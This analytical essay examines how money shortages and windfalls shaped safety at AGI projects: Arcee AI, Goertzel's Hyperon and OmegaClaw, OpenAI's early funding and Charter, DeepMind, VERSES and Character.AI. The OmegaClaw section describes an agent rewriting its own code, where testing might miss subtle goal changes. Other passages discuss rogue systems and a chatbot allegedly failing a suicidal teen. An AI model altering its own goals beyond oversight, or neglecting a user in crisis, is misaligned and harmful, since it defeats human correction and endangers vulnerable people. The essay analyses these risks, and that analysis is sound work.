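Companies also learn from small accidents. A factory that cuts its maintenance soon sees more injuries, lost working days and lawsuits, but a company that stops testing for a rare disaster will probably see nothing go wrong, and its accounts will look better. Cohn and Wardlaw point out that because serious accidents are infrequent, managers find it hard to justify to investors the cost of preventing them. Work that prevents common injuries, such as setting a speed limit for forklifts, may not prevent disasters, such as one caused by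 a faulty valve.

An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. The US Chemical Safety Board blamed it partly on a decision, made because of pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve. BP was one of the largest companies in the world, so a company can face this pressure without being short of money.

Risk shifting should be stronger for catastrophes than for the accidents in these studies, although none of them tests this. An employer pays for most injuries through compensation, higher wages or lost work, so it has a reason to prevent them even when money is tight. It cannot pay for a disaster that costs ten times what it owns, and most of that loss would fall on others.

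### Arcee AI's bet

In late 2025 the American start-up Arcee AI bet much of its remaining cash on training one open-weight model, Trinity Large. Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* describes Arcee as a San Francisco company with about 30 staff that had raised $50 million in total. The model cost roughly $20 million and trained for 33 days on 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips. VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T checkpoint offer rare look* calls the run a "back the company" bet. Arcee is a borderline case of a small AGI project, because it presents Trinity Large as a model that businesses can run and adapt themselves, but its finances are a good example of how a shortage of money affects a small developer.

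Arcee's founders had struggled to raise money. An early investor, Joe Floyd, told the reporters that other investors had turned the company down because its success would hurt their stakes in Anthropic or OpenAI. Many also doubted that a company could earn much from a model anyone can download for free.

*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) attributes several decisions to limited time and compute. The team judged its changes for handling long texts mainly by one quick test of how well the model found facts hidden in a long document. Partway through the main training run, the team also changed how it fed documents to the model, because early results looked too good to save the change for a later model.

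Trinity Large is built mostly from groups of 256 small networks, called experts, and only four in each group work on any given piece of text. In early runs, some experts fell out of use and the model stopped improving. The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* reports that the team introduced a new balancing method and five other fixes at the same time because it was short of time. Training then ran smoothly to the end, but it is hard to know which of the six changes solved the problem. A team in a hurry may therefore not fully understand why its system works, which is a disadvantage for safety even if the team skipped no tests.

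The model card for Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Preview* includes test results for general knowledge, graduate-level science and competition mathematics. Sirovatka and colleagues also describe an evaluation on standard benchmarks. Such tests don't measure whether a model would help someone break into a computer or make a weapon, or how easily a user could remove its safeguards. Mint's article covers Arcee's money, chips and staff but doesn't mention safety tests, which a business article could easily leave out. These sources don't establish that Arcee skipped safety testing, so the case is not evidence that a shortage of money reduced it.

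Arcee also released a raw copy of the model from an earlier stage of training. VentureBeat describes this copy as useful to companies in regulated industries, which can audit it and do their own alignment. This helps careful users, but it also leaves alignment to whoever downloads the model.

When Arcee bet its cash on a training run, its investors and staff stood to lose if the run failed and gain if it succeeded. Such a bet becomes risk shifting only if the finished model endangers other people and the company releases it anyway because it needs the money.

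The bet succeeded. A version released in April 2026, Trinity-Large-Thinking, scored 91.9 on PinchBench, a test of AI agents, close to the 93.3 scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was well behind Opus on graduate-level science. In September, *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (Dina, 2026) reported that investors now valued the company at more than four times its earlier $240 million. But start-ups that make the same bet and lose attract much less attention, so one success is weak evidence of how often such bets succeed.

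### When money is plentiful

Arcee planned to spend its new capital on larger and more capable models, as any AI company probably would. This is the main reason to doubt that more money makes a project safer. The small project imagined earlier had a 2% chance of reaching a dangerous capability and a 50% chance that its safeguards would then fail. If a large investment pays for a safety team that cuts the chance of failure to 20%, but also for enough compute to raise the chance of a dangerous capability to 10%, the chance of both happening still doubles, from 1% to 2%.

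Money can also reduce safety by narrowing a race. In Armstrong's model, if all teams know each other's capabilities and enmity is at its maximum, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up. An investor who helps the second team cut that lead from 0.5 to 0.2 therefore lowers the leader's safety level from 50% to 20%, even if neither team is short of money.

On the other hand, a rich company has more to lose. In the example of the nearly bankrupt founders, liability failed because they had nothing for a court to take. A company with assets of 1,000 would have to count the full 50 in expected harm. It could also wait for its test results, since it would not need the release to survive. It is unclear whether these advantages outweigh the extra capability, and there doesn't seem to be a study of AI companies like those of airlines and mines.

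The mining study is the best evidence for the opposite case, and it suggests that the source of the money matters. Among mines that belonged to larger groups, and so could probably draw on the parent company's cash, a 1% rise in the price of the mine's own metal increased injuries by 0.16%. Among independent mines the increase was 0.07%, perhaps because the extra cash helped them more. Venture capital raised in a boom resembles a rise in a mine's own metal price, since the enthusiasm that attracts the money also gives the team more to lose from each month of delay. A grant that pays a small team's salaries for six months, regardless of what the team releases, is more like cash from another mine in the same group.

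## OpenCog and Hyperon: an AGI project with irregular funding

Ben Goertzel has funded AGI research with government grants, private donations and money from a cryptocurrency boom, and for long periods he had very little money. He is a mathematician whose 2005 book *Artificial General Intelligence* helped popularise the term. His main projects are OpenCog, an open-source framework from the late 2000s, and its successor, Hyperon. Both combine several kinds of AI instead of relying on one large neural network. He explained the work and his views on safety in a 2026 debate with Liron Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, on a programme about the danger that AI will wipe out humanity.

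### Grants, donations and tokens

In *Goertzel vs Epstein*, Goertzel recalls that in 2001 he was struggling to pay the rent for his wife and three young children. Few people took AGI seriously, and over the years he asked hundreds of potential funders for money. That year, the financier Jeffrey Epstein gave about $100,000 for a one-year research fellowship at the University of New Mexico. Goertzel also ran small AI businesses, including StockMood, which predicted stock market sentiment. He closed it after the 2008 crash, when sentiment was clearly going to stay negative for some time.

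In the 2010s the Hong Kong government helped pay for several OpenCog projects at the city's Polytechnic University. *OpenCog Hong Kong Project* describes one that aimed to build a simple AGI inside a video game. The government paid 90% of the cost, about $360,000, and Goertzel's consulting company, Novamente, paid the other 10%, about $40,000. Most of the money was for salaries, including those of a lead researcher, three other AI programmers and a game programmer. According to LittleSis, a database of links between influential people, a grant for 2013 and 2014 paid six programmers to work on OpenCog. The grant's official subject was toy robots that could learn, communicate and bond with people.

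Some of Novamente's share also came from Epstein. Mycroft's *Epstein funded AI pioneer, helped him get HK$8.9 million in Hong Kong* reports that at least $113,000 from Epstein helped Goertzel secure the HK$8.9 million in grants. Yeni Şafak's *Epstein funded Hong Kong AI research through disgraced financier's grants* values the grants at about $1.14 million, roughly ten times Epstein's contribution. Mycroft found no evidence connecting Goertzel with Epstein's crimes.

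Goertzel puts the total from Epstein at about $360,000 over seventeen years. He says about $100,000 came after Epstein's 2008 jail sentence, but the amounts he lists from 2009 onwards add up to about $260,000. He regrets taking the money and admits he did not look into Epstein's background. He thinks the difficulty of keeping AGI research going made him "a perfect target". He says Epstein never tried to control the research, so the shortage of money seems to have affected Goertzel's choice of funder more than the work.

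In December 2017, Goertzel's new organisation, SingularityNET, which was building an online marketplace for AI services, sold a digital token called AGI to the public. FinSMEs (2017) reports that the sale raised $36 million in under 60 seconds, about 30 times the value of the Hong Kong grants. Buyers had wanted $361 million worth, so SingularityNET capped what each could spend. Goertzel wrote in *SingularityNET’s Ben Goertzel has a grand vision for the future of AI* that he had "finally gotten some significant funding".

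SingularityNET kept some tokens to pay developers, so this budget rises and falls with the token's price. In 2024 the token merged with two others into one called ASI, short for artificial superintelligence. All the ASI tokens in existence were worth $541 million at the time of the debate, but that figure includes tokens owned by other people, so it is a poor guide to how much the researchers could spend.

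By 2026 Goertzel was looking for more money, because the work needed far more compute and people than it had. In *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, he appealed for investors, researchers and experienced managers to join a new organisation, OpenBGI (BGI stands for "beneficial general intelligence"). Its nonprofit half, the OpenBGI Foundation, is to hold the open-source code and protect the mission. The commercial half, OpenBGI Labs, is to form joint ventures in fields such as medicine, robotics and software development.

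### What Hyperon is designed to do

Hyperon keeps knowledge in a network of linked items called the Atomspace. Several programs can read and change the network, so each can build on what the others have found. Suppose the network records that Anna is allergic to nuts and that a certain cake probably contains almonds. A logic program can infer that the cake is probably unsafe for her and add this conclusion to the network. Another program selects which items the system should focus on, and a third makes random changes to small programs and keeps the ones that work best. A language model, by contrast, stores what it has learned in billions of weights, where any particular fact is hard to find.

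Hyperon has its own programming language, MeTTa, designed for programs that rewrite themselves. Goertzel's team is also developing FabricPC, software that trains neural networks by a method called predictive coding. Companies usually freeze a language model's weights after training, so the model does not learn permanently from its conversations. Goertzel hopes predictive coding will let a network's weights keep changing while the system is in use.

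The team spent about three years making all this run at large scale. IT Brief UK's *SingularityNET stories* dates the public launch of the Hyperon framework to November 2025. The most concrete result Goertzel described to Shapira is OmegaClaw, an AI agent that combines an ordinary language model with Hyperon's memory and logic. It remembers what it did, why, and whom it was talking to. A user can suggest an improvement to its memory or reasoning, and OmegaClaw can rewrite its own code during the conversation.

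Goertzel said that OmegaClaw was not yet AGI but could do far more than he had expected. This was his impression, and he acknowledged that the improvement might not show up on benchmarks. Much of OmegaClaw's ability comes from a language model that somebody else trained. OmegaClaw is therefore evidence that Hyperon can give an agent a better memory, but not that Hyperon's other parts together produce general intelligence.

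Goertzel argues that larger language models are bringing diminishing gains and that his approach will soon have an opportunity to prove itself. He thinks human-level AGI could arrive within 12 to 18 months, though he says it could easily take three or four years. Frontier models have continued to improve quickly since he wrote this, partly because companies now give them tools and memory, which he also considers necessary. His forecasts should carry little weight, because in the late 2000s he argued in talks that human-level AGI was possible in ten years "if we really, really try".

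### The case for open and decentralised AGI

Goertzel told Shapira that he began working on AGI out of curiosity. As a boy in the early 1970s, he found a used copy of *The Prometheus Project*, in which the physicist Gerald Feinberg predicted machines smarter than people within a few decades. He later came to believe that AGI could end ageing and scarcity, and that humanity might destroy itself without it. When asked whether he would double the speed of all AI research, he said yes, because he thinks he would still reach AGI before the large companies. In Armstrong's race model, a team this averse to a rival winning has a strong reason to cut safety.

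He expects AGI to become significantly superhuman within six to twelve months. It could rewrite its own software to run 10 to 100 times more efficiently, then adapt chip factories to make better hardware. He estimates months rather than a week only because he thinks a sensible AGI would be cautious about modifying its own mind.

Goertzel thinks the most dangerous period would be when AGI systems are powerful but people can still use them against one another. He does not trust anyone, including himself, with the first AGI, and would rather have groups in every country each running their own than have Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin control one each. He therefore plans to run AGI on a worldwide network of computers that nobody owns. He adds that a single faction will very probably capture any AGI that can be captured, and that governments and hospitals will want systems they can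 inspect.

These arguments apply best to the risk of a takeover of the project. If a board or an investor tried to use Hyperon for another purpose, the developers could take the public code and continue without them. Outsiders can also find faults that a company might hide. But anyone can copy the code and remove the AGI's compassionate goals. One such copy could cause a catastrophe unless the well-behaved copies contained it.

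### Shapira's objections

Shapira objected that if many independent groups have superhuman AI, it is hard to see what would keep them in balance. Goertzel answered that superintelligent systems could exchange parts of their minds directly and would form a "mindplex", something between a society and a single mind. He thinks cooperation solves more problems than conflict does. But his answer describes the world after superintelligence, and he agreed that a rogue system was more likely to appear before then.

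They also disagreed about whether a very intelligent system could have terrible values. Goertzel called this idea, known as the orthogonality thesis, dishonest and misleading. He conceded that such a system is probably possible in principle, but he cares about which systems people will actually build. He compared alignment to raising children. In his view, developers should give an AGI compassionate goals from the start, then work with it on useful projects as it matures. Shapira objected that children are born with much of their capacity for compassion. Goertzel agreed and said that developers would have to design the same capacity into an AGI.

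When Shapira argued that powerful systems pursuing different goals would come into conflict, Goertzel called this a childish way of looking at the universe. He said a superintelligence might care as little about winning as he cares about beating his five-year-old daughter at tag. This doesn't answer the objection very well, because a system that doesn't care about winning can still need the same land or energy as someone else.

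Goertzel's case is weakest on AI that rewrites itself. He believes he has a mathematical argument that a well-designed, compassionate superintelligence would probably keep its values, since it could simulate the effects of a change to itself before making it. He could not extend the argument to a system of roughly human intelligence, which has too little computing power for such simulations, or show that an AGI with bad values would become kind. The argument is therefore least useful for the months between AGI and superintelligence, the period that worries him most.

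### Safety practice

OmegaClaw has already gone wrong in small ways. Sometimes it changed its own code until it stopped working, and sometimes it misunderstood a request and did something else. At first it edited its code in the running system, but Goertzel told Shapira that it now tests each change on a copy of itself. This should catch a change that breaks the program, but it could miss one that subtly alters the system's goals while leaving it able to run normally.

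At the time of the debate, OmegaClaw had no sophisticated goal system. The team expected to add one by the end of summer 2026 and then study how alignment fails in practice. When Shapira asked when he would start giving up some capability for better alignment, Goertzel said his projects had not reached that point. He thinks the present systems are too weak to be dangerous, except that, like any language model, they can help people do dangerous things.

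Containment would make OmegaClaw less useful, because it could no longer look up facts on the internet. Goertzel said that a similar system cut off from the internet was much less interesting.

In DL News' *SingularityNET CEO on the ASI Alliance and the future of decentralised AGI*, Goertzel said that safety would come from code whose behaviour people can verify in advance and from democratic control of the network. The planned safeguards include time locks, which delay changes, and votes by token holders. Verification can show that a program meets its specification, but someone still has to specify what counts as harm, and Goertzel told Shapira that nobody has a workable formal model of the human world. Voting by token gives the most power to whoever owns the most tokens, so it is poorly suited to preventing capture by the rich.

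In the debate, Goertzel did not mention outside reviewers or a rule for withholding a dangerous release. Shapira did not ask about either, so Goertzel's silence is not evidence that the project lacks them.

### What the funding history did to the work

The shortage of money almost certainly slowed OpenCog. Its five or six programmers worked on short grants and had to build what each funder wanted, first characters for a video game and then friendly toy robots. Goertzel blames the missed ten-year target on the world's failure to fund a serious attempt. But $36 million did not produce AGI either, and the difficulty of getting so many different methods to work together may have mattered as much as the budget.

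Lack of money also holds back the mathematics that his safety case needs. Goertzel gave Shapira the example of Josef Urban, a Czech researcher who is translating all known mathematics into a form computers can check but cannot afford enough server time. A formal model of the human world would be far harder to build, and nobody is funding a large attempt.

Hyperon's code is open partly out of financial necessity. Goertzel does not expect to raise as much as OpenAI or Anthropic, and he thinks volunteers and the spare capacity of people's phones and laptops are the only way to beat them. If Hyperon became dangerous, he could not easily close the code without losing the contributors and computers he depends on. This dependence is the clearest way a tight budget could raise the risk later, although he would probably favour open code even if he were rich.

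So far the lack of money seems to have reduced the danger by keeping the systems weak, though OmegaClaw's use of other people's language models is weakening that protection. If OpenBGI raises the money it wants, the Foundation will have to maintain its influence alongside a commercial partner. Goertzel wants the Foundation to have its own money and staff so that the commercial side cannot sideline it once AGI arrives. He says OpenAI should have been set up this way.

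## OpenAI from 2015 to 2019: a small nonprofit that lost its main funder

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit that depended on donations, with a handful of researchers who wanted to build AGI safely, and before Google. By 2019 its largest early donor, Elon Musk, had left the board and stopped most of his payments. That year OpenAI set up a company and started taking investors' money, which began the change Goertzel objects to. Musk later sued, and many of the founders' messages became public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects these messages, which are unusually candid, but each side chose which ones to publish or show the court.

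### The pledge and the money

In June 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, proposed to Musk that they start an AGI laboratory with seven to ten people. He wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement". In November he planned bylaws that would require the board's consent before anyone could release technology that might endanger humanity.

The $1 billion figure was partly for appearances. Musk told his co-founder Greg Brockman that they needed "a much bigger number than $100M to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. He suggested announcing $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) described its research as "free from financial obligations". According to The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015), OpenAI expected to spend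 only a tiny fraction of the money in the next few years.

OpenAI never received most of the pledged money. In a court motion, OpenAI (2025) said it received about $133.2 million in donations from 2016 to 2020, or 13% of the pledge. Musk gave about $38 million. According to the judge's January 2026 order (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*), this consisted of $12.7 million for office rent and quarterly donations of $5 million, which implies about five quarterly donations.

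Musk's share was therefore 29% of the five-year total. LegalReader reports that he claims to have provided about 60% of the early funding. Both figures can be right if most of the other donors' money came later.

### The 2017 estimates of compute costs

In June 2017, Ilya Sutskever, the founder who led OpenAI's research, explained to Musk why it needed more hardware. Universities had been able to keep up with Google because a large cluster of computers let a laboratory run more experiments, but not bigger ones. Researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of GPUs in a single experiment, so Sutskever thought a laboratory now needed a cluster at least 10 to 100 times larger than before to compete.

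A month later he asked for an increase from 600 GPUs to 5,000. He expected the equipment to cost no more than $12 million over the next year, and running it to cost $5 million to $6 million. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, had around 100,000 GPUs. He thought AGI would ultimately take less than $10 billion in hardware.

Musk's donations of $20 million a year would have covered the first step. But at that rate he would have needed 500 years to pay $10 billion, and even the full pledge would have covered only a tenth of it. Sutskever's hardware figure was, if anything, too low. Microsoft alone invested $13.75 billion between 2019 and 2024, according to FindLaw's copy of the order. His forecasts still deserve some caution, since he also expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years.

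### The dispute over control

In July 2017, Brockman reported that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right at first but might not be any longer. Brockman and Sutskever agreed, and the founders began negotiating the terms of a for-profit company. Musk wanted to own more than half the shares, be chief executive and appoint four directors, while the other founders together would appoint three. He expected his share of board votes to fall to about 25% as the board grew.

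On September 20, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that this gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They said they had kept quiet about it partly because they were thinking of their own financial returns. Musk answered within minutes that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed to continue with it.

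Brockman sounds less committed in his private notes, which the judge quotes in her order. In November he wrote that turning OpenAI into a company without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt", and days later that "it would be nice to be making the billions". The founders seem to have genuinely feared that one person would control AGI, but they also hoped to become rich.

In January 2018, a month after SingularityNET's token sale, OpenAI was considering its own token sale as another source of money. Altman told Musk that members of the safety team had many concerns about unintended effects. Musk refused to support the sale because he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility, and the founders dropped it. This is a rare documented case of a safety team objecting to a way of raising money.

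Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, then suggested that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla as its "cash cow". He warned that OpenAI could not compete with Google on its existing funding, and that publishing its research might help Google for free. He also feared that outside investors would push the work in the wrong direction. OpenAI (2024) says in its own account that its staff did not want to work at Tesla. Musk resigned from the board in February 2018 but kept paying OpenAI's rent until September 2020.

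### The Charter and its "assist" clause

Six weeks after Musk's resignation, Altman sent him a draft of the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles due for publication the following week. In it, OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty" was to humanity. Its most unusual promise was to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next 2 years".

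According to the draft, the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for adequate precautions. A laboratory that joins the leader removes one competitor and shows that it can accept a rival's success. In Armstrong's model, both generally make the race safer.

But under the clause, OpenAI would decide whether a rival was safe enough and close enough to AGI. Its founders distrusted DeepMind, Google's other AI laboratory, which was the rival they feared most. Musk had written that a DeepMind victory would be really bad news, and Brockman and Sutskever worried that its head, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship". OpenAI might therefore not have applied the clause to DeepMind, the project most likely to trigger it. VERSES, a much smaller company, later invoked the clause on its own behalf.

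The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the grounds that policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Except in the one situation where it had promised to stop competing, OpenAI therefore had to stay among the leading developers, which was expensive.

### Independence in exchange for capital

Brockman had told Musk in January 2018 that potential backers had some appetite for donations but a "very large appetite for investments". On March 11, 2019, OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit's control. First-round investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and any returns above the caps would belong to the nonprofit. According to the judge's order, the caps added up to more than $250 billion, and OpenAI moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property into the company.

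OpenAI was short of money only relative to what it wanted to build. In December 2018, Altman told Musk that it should have enough money for about two years, even if it grew aggressively. The imagined team with four months of funding left is therefore a poor model for this case. OpenAI had time to negotiate, and it used some of that time to write the Charter into its investors' agreements.

OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft show most clearly what it gave up. In 2016, Microsoft offered cheap computing if OpenAI would promote Microsoft's products. Musk said the terms made him feel nauseous, and Microsoft dropped the promotion and agreed that either side could leave at any time. In July 2019, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in the new company in exchange for a right to up to $20 billion of its profits. According to FindLaw's copy of the order, Microsoft would also build OpenAI a supercomputer,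 become its only cloud provider, and have the sole right to sell one of OpenAI's models for a year, during which OpenAI could not make that model open source.

OpenAI had replaced a donor who could stop paying with an investor that also supplied its computers. This resembles the case of a new funder changing a project's purpose, but the new money probably affected safety more by easing the shortage of compute that had limited what OpenAI could build. With Microsoft's supercomputers, OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022, and became one of the frontier companies that other laboratories had to race against.

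### Which commitments survived

| Commitment | Starting point | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom from financial obligations | December 2015 | Ended in March 2019, when investors gained a right to capped returns |
| Open-source technology "when applicable" | December 2015 | Gave way to a one-year exclusive licence in July 2019; OpenAI removed the wording from its certificate of incorporation in April 2020 |
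| Control by a nonprofit | December 2015 | Survived in 2019; only directors without a financial stake could vote where investors' interests conflicted with the mission |
| Assisting a safer rival | April 2018 | Survived in 2019; the draft announcement of the company offered a merger even if investors received nothing |

OpenAI's loss of openness is not good evidence that commercial pressure weakened safety. In January 2016, when donations still paid for everything, Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AGI, because an unscrupulous developer with enough hardware might use the published work to build something unsafe. He added that sharing everything helped recruitment in the meantime. The launch announcement, as copied in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), called for distributing AI as broadly "as is possible safely", but the version on OpenAI's website no longer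 includes "safely". Microsoft's exclusive licence, by contrast, served a commercial purpose and had little to do with preventing misuse.

None of these documents gives the number of people working on safety or the time they spent testing models, so the documents do not show whether safety practice improved or worsened. The March 2019 draft announcement lists safety as one of the company's three main areas, alongside capabilities and policy, but gives no budget for it.

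In February 2022, Altman told Microsoft of plans to restructure OpenAI again. One stated aim was to remove the nonprofit from formal control. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI finished converting to a for-profit business in October 2025. The safeguards OpenAI negotiated when it had two years of funding left were thus open to renegotiation whenever it needed more capital.

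### Whether losing Musk caused the change

Musk's withdrawal may have pushed OpenAI into commercial competition. He had promised to make up any shortfall in the $1 billion. Without him, Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions of dollars in donations, according to a message from Shivon Zilis, an adviser to both sides. Another possible explanation is that the cost of compute would have forced any laboratory with OpenAI's ambitions to seek investors, whoever its donors were.

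The second explanation fits the record better. The founders were already discussing a company in July 2017, two months before they fell out. In December 2018, Musk wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately". He had also proposed a company under his control and a merger with Tesla, so OpenAI would probably have become commercial even if he had stayed.

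The timing is less decisive than it looks, though. PBS News' *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* dates Musk's contributions to the period from December 2015 to May 2017. Those dates don't fit the rent, but they may be right for the quarterly donations, which would then have stopped before Sutskever made his estimates. OpenAI could also have chosen to remain small. Training GPT-2 cost it only tens of thousands of dollars. High costs forced it to find investors only because it had decided to stay at the frontier, and some of its founders stood to gain from that decision. Musk's departure probably affected when OpenAI took investors' money, from whom and on what terms, more than whether it took any.

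Budgets and fundraising records would help show how much Musk's departure and the cost of compute each mattered. Musk's departure can't have been the main cause if OpenAI was already planning to raise billions from investors while he was still making quarterly donations. If OpenAI turned down firm offers of very large donations in 2018, the cost of compute can't have been the whole explanation. In September 2017, Altman mentioned a donor who might give around $100 million if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit, but the donor had not committed.

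OpenAI's lawyers argued at trial that the restructuring was necessary to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). The jury found after two hours that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict on May 18, 2026, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The trial therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

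Musk said he would appeal. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language review of the case, reports that he had not yet filed a notice of appeal, because the judge had not entered the separate final judgment he had requested. As of autumn 2026, OpenAI's counterclaims and his antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending, and a court-appointed mediator was trying to settle the whole dispute.

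OpenAI probably would not have been safer with Musk as its funder. He told the court that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk" and agreed that this applied to xAI, the competitor he founded in 2023. OpenAI's side also confronted him about having called OpenAI's safety team "jackasses", according to *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial*.

### DeepMind's sale to Google

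DeepMind had made a similar exchange five years earlier. It was a small London company founded in 2010 to build AGI. Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind's founders sought two conditions for the sale, an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology and a ban on military applications.

DeepMind gave up its independence all at once, but its new parent, Google, could afford the research. Karpathy put DeepMind's 2016 operating expenses at around $250 million, excluding compute, which was nearly twice what OpenAI received in donations in five years. DeepMind still had to share Google's computers, and Sutskever had heard that Google Brain's neural networks used up DeepMind's compute allowance.

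OpenAI's nonprofit kept legal control of the company that took the investors' money, whereas DeepMind's founders had to rely on promises from Google, their new owner. Google never disclosed who sat on the ethics board, so outsiders could not judge whether the board imposed any limits. DeepMind later spent years negotiating for more legal independence, but the talks failed in 2021.

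## VERSES and Character.AI: what happened when the money ran out

OpenAI and DeepMind each found a rich partner while they could still pay their staff. VERSES, a Vancouver company that hoped to reach AGI with ideas from neuroscience, looked for a partner but didn't find one, and it gave up AI research in June 2026. Character.AI, a Californian chatbot company, filed for bankruptcy that October. Its bankruptcy left an unusually detailed record of what happens to a failed AI company's models, data and people, although it is not a small AGI project, since it had around 70 staff in 2025 and had already abandoned its AGI plans.

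### Active inference and the appeal to OpenAI

VERSES based its software on active inference, a theory of the brain developed by its chief scientist, the neuroscientist Karl Friston. An active-inference agent uses a probabilistic model of the world to predict what it will sense, and tries to keep its surprise low. Surprise is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what it then sensed, so an event it thought 90% likely has a surprise of 0.1, and one it thought 1% likely, 4.6. The agent can lower its surprise by correcting its beliefs, or by acting to bring about the outcomes it prefers, which it treats as predictions. It also acts to gain information. A robot looking for keys in a dark room might switch on the light first, although that brings it no closer to the keys. The calculations quickly become enormous, because 30 yes-or-no facts can combine in more than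 a billion ways.

VERSES announced in December 2023 that it had found a way around this problem. *Claiming 'significant breakthrough,' AI company seeks support from OpenAI* (Wright, 2023) reports that the company published an open letter in the New York Times on December 19. A few weeks earlier, Sam Altman had told an audience in Cambridge that AGI needed another breakthrough beyond language models. In VERSES AI's *An Open Letter to the Board of Directors at OpenAI*, chief executive Gabriel René claimed to have a promising one. He wrote that the company's agents often outperformed deep learning with far less data, and that people could see how they made decisions. He asked OpenAI for help under the clause in its Charter about assisting a safer rival.

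VERSES had a weak claim to that help. The clause was meant for projects close to success, but René gave no date for AGI and said the work was in its early stages. He also gave few technical details, as Wright noted. He promised "superior alignability", the kind of safety claim Byrnes hears from almost everyone trying to replace language models. Being able to read an agent's goals would help, but the goals could still be bad. OpenAI does not seem to have accepted the invitation.

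### How VERSES ran out of money

On January 16, 2026, VERSES AI (2026) announced that it was cutting its staff by about half. It had already furloughed some employees, and some executives were deferring their salaries. René and his co-founder Dan Mapes resigned in February, for what VERSES AI called personal reasons. The interim chief executive, David Scott, promised to turn the research into products and bring in revenue soon, starting with financial services, so the shortage of money had narrowed the company's purpose before any new funder arrived.

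Scott then spent four months looking for investors, a merger partner or a buyer for the company's assets, but could not close a deal. On June 18, VERSES AI announced the end of its AI research, citing limited capital, the state of its products and the time it would take to earn revenue. Its president and chief technology officer resigned over disagreements with the board, partly about unpaid wages. Friston resigned too. The chief financial officer and Scott left at the end of June, and on July 9 VERSES AI described its AI work in the past tense.

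It is unclear what happened to the code and patents. No sale had closed by June 18, so VERSES presumably still owned them then. It was ending a licensing agreement with Prodigii AI but did not explain what the agreement covered. The July statement mentions neither the code nor the patents. It is also unclear where most of the researchers went. The underlying theory doesn't depend on the company, since Friston co-authored a 2022 book on active inference that anyone can build on.

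If VERSES had been close to AGI, somebody would probably have bought its technology. The lack of a buyer is only modest evidence that it wasn't close, though, because Byrnes expects a successful new method to look unimpressive until shortly before it becomes dangerous. The shortage of money clearly stopped the research. The company's announcements contain no sign of a rushed release, but they don't describe any safety testing either.

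### Character.AI before its bankruptcy

Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the transformer, and Daniel De Freitas left Google and founded Character.AI in 2021. Its users talk to chatbots that play celebrities, fictional characters or companions. According to Futurism's *Billion-Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI*, the company's mission was to "bring personalized superintelligence to everyone on Earth". Forristal reports in *The AI graveyard* that the company raised $150 million in 2023 at a valuation of $1 billion.

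In 2024, Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion for a deal that brought back both of Character.AI's founders and some of their researchers. The Decoder's *Google acquires key AI talent and tech from Character.AI* describes the licence to Character.AI's technology as non-exclusive, so the company could keep using it. ynet's *הבטיחה לשנות את העולם, הסתבכה עם צעירים שהתאבדו* reports that 30 other employees moved to Google and that Shazeer has since left Google for OpenAI. Character.AI stopped developing its own models and turned to open-weight ones from DeepSeek, Meta and others, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. In 2025, its new chief executive, Karandeep Anand, confirmed that the company had given up on AGI.

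Character.AI avoided the cost of training by using other people's models, but it still had to pay for the compute to serve millions of users. BetaKit's *Is Character.ai the first AI domino?* reports operating expenses of $18.5 million a month in 2025, mostly for compute, and revenue of $2.8 million that December. The company later cut its costs. Business Today's *Character.AI bankruptcy explained* (2026) reports a compute bill of $56.1 million for January to August 2026, or about $7 million a month. Monthly revenue peaked at $5.3 million in August, which was not enough to cover compute alone.

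The best-known harm linked to the company came before its finances collapsed. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after becoming attached to one of its chatbots. Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026) reports that his mother sued, alleging the company had failed to offer help when he expressed suicidal thoughts. Character.AI and Google settled several families' lawsuits in early 2026. Kentucky, in a case described by Smalley, alleges that the founders left Google because Google considered their technology too dangerous to release. The state also quotes Shazeer as saying on a 2023 podcast that the fun was to "throw something out there and let people use it however they want". If the allegations are true, the founders' attitude mattered more than any lack of money.

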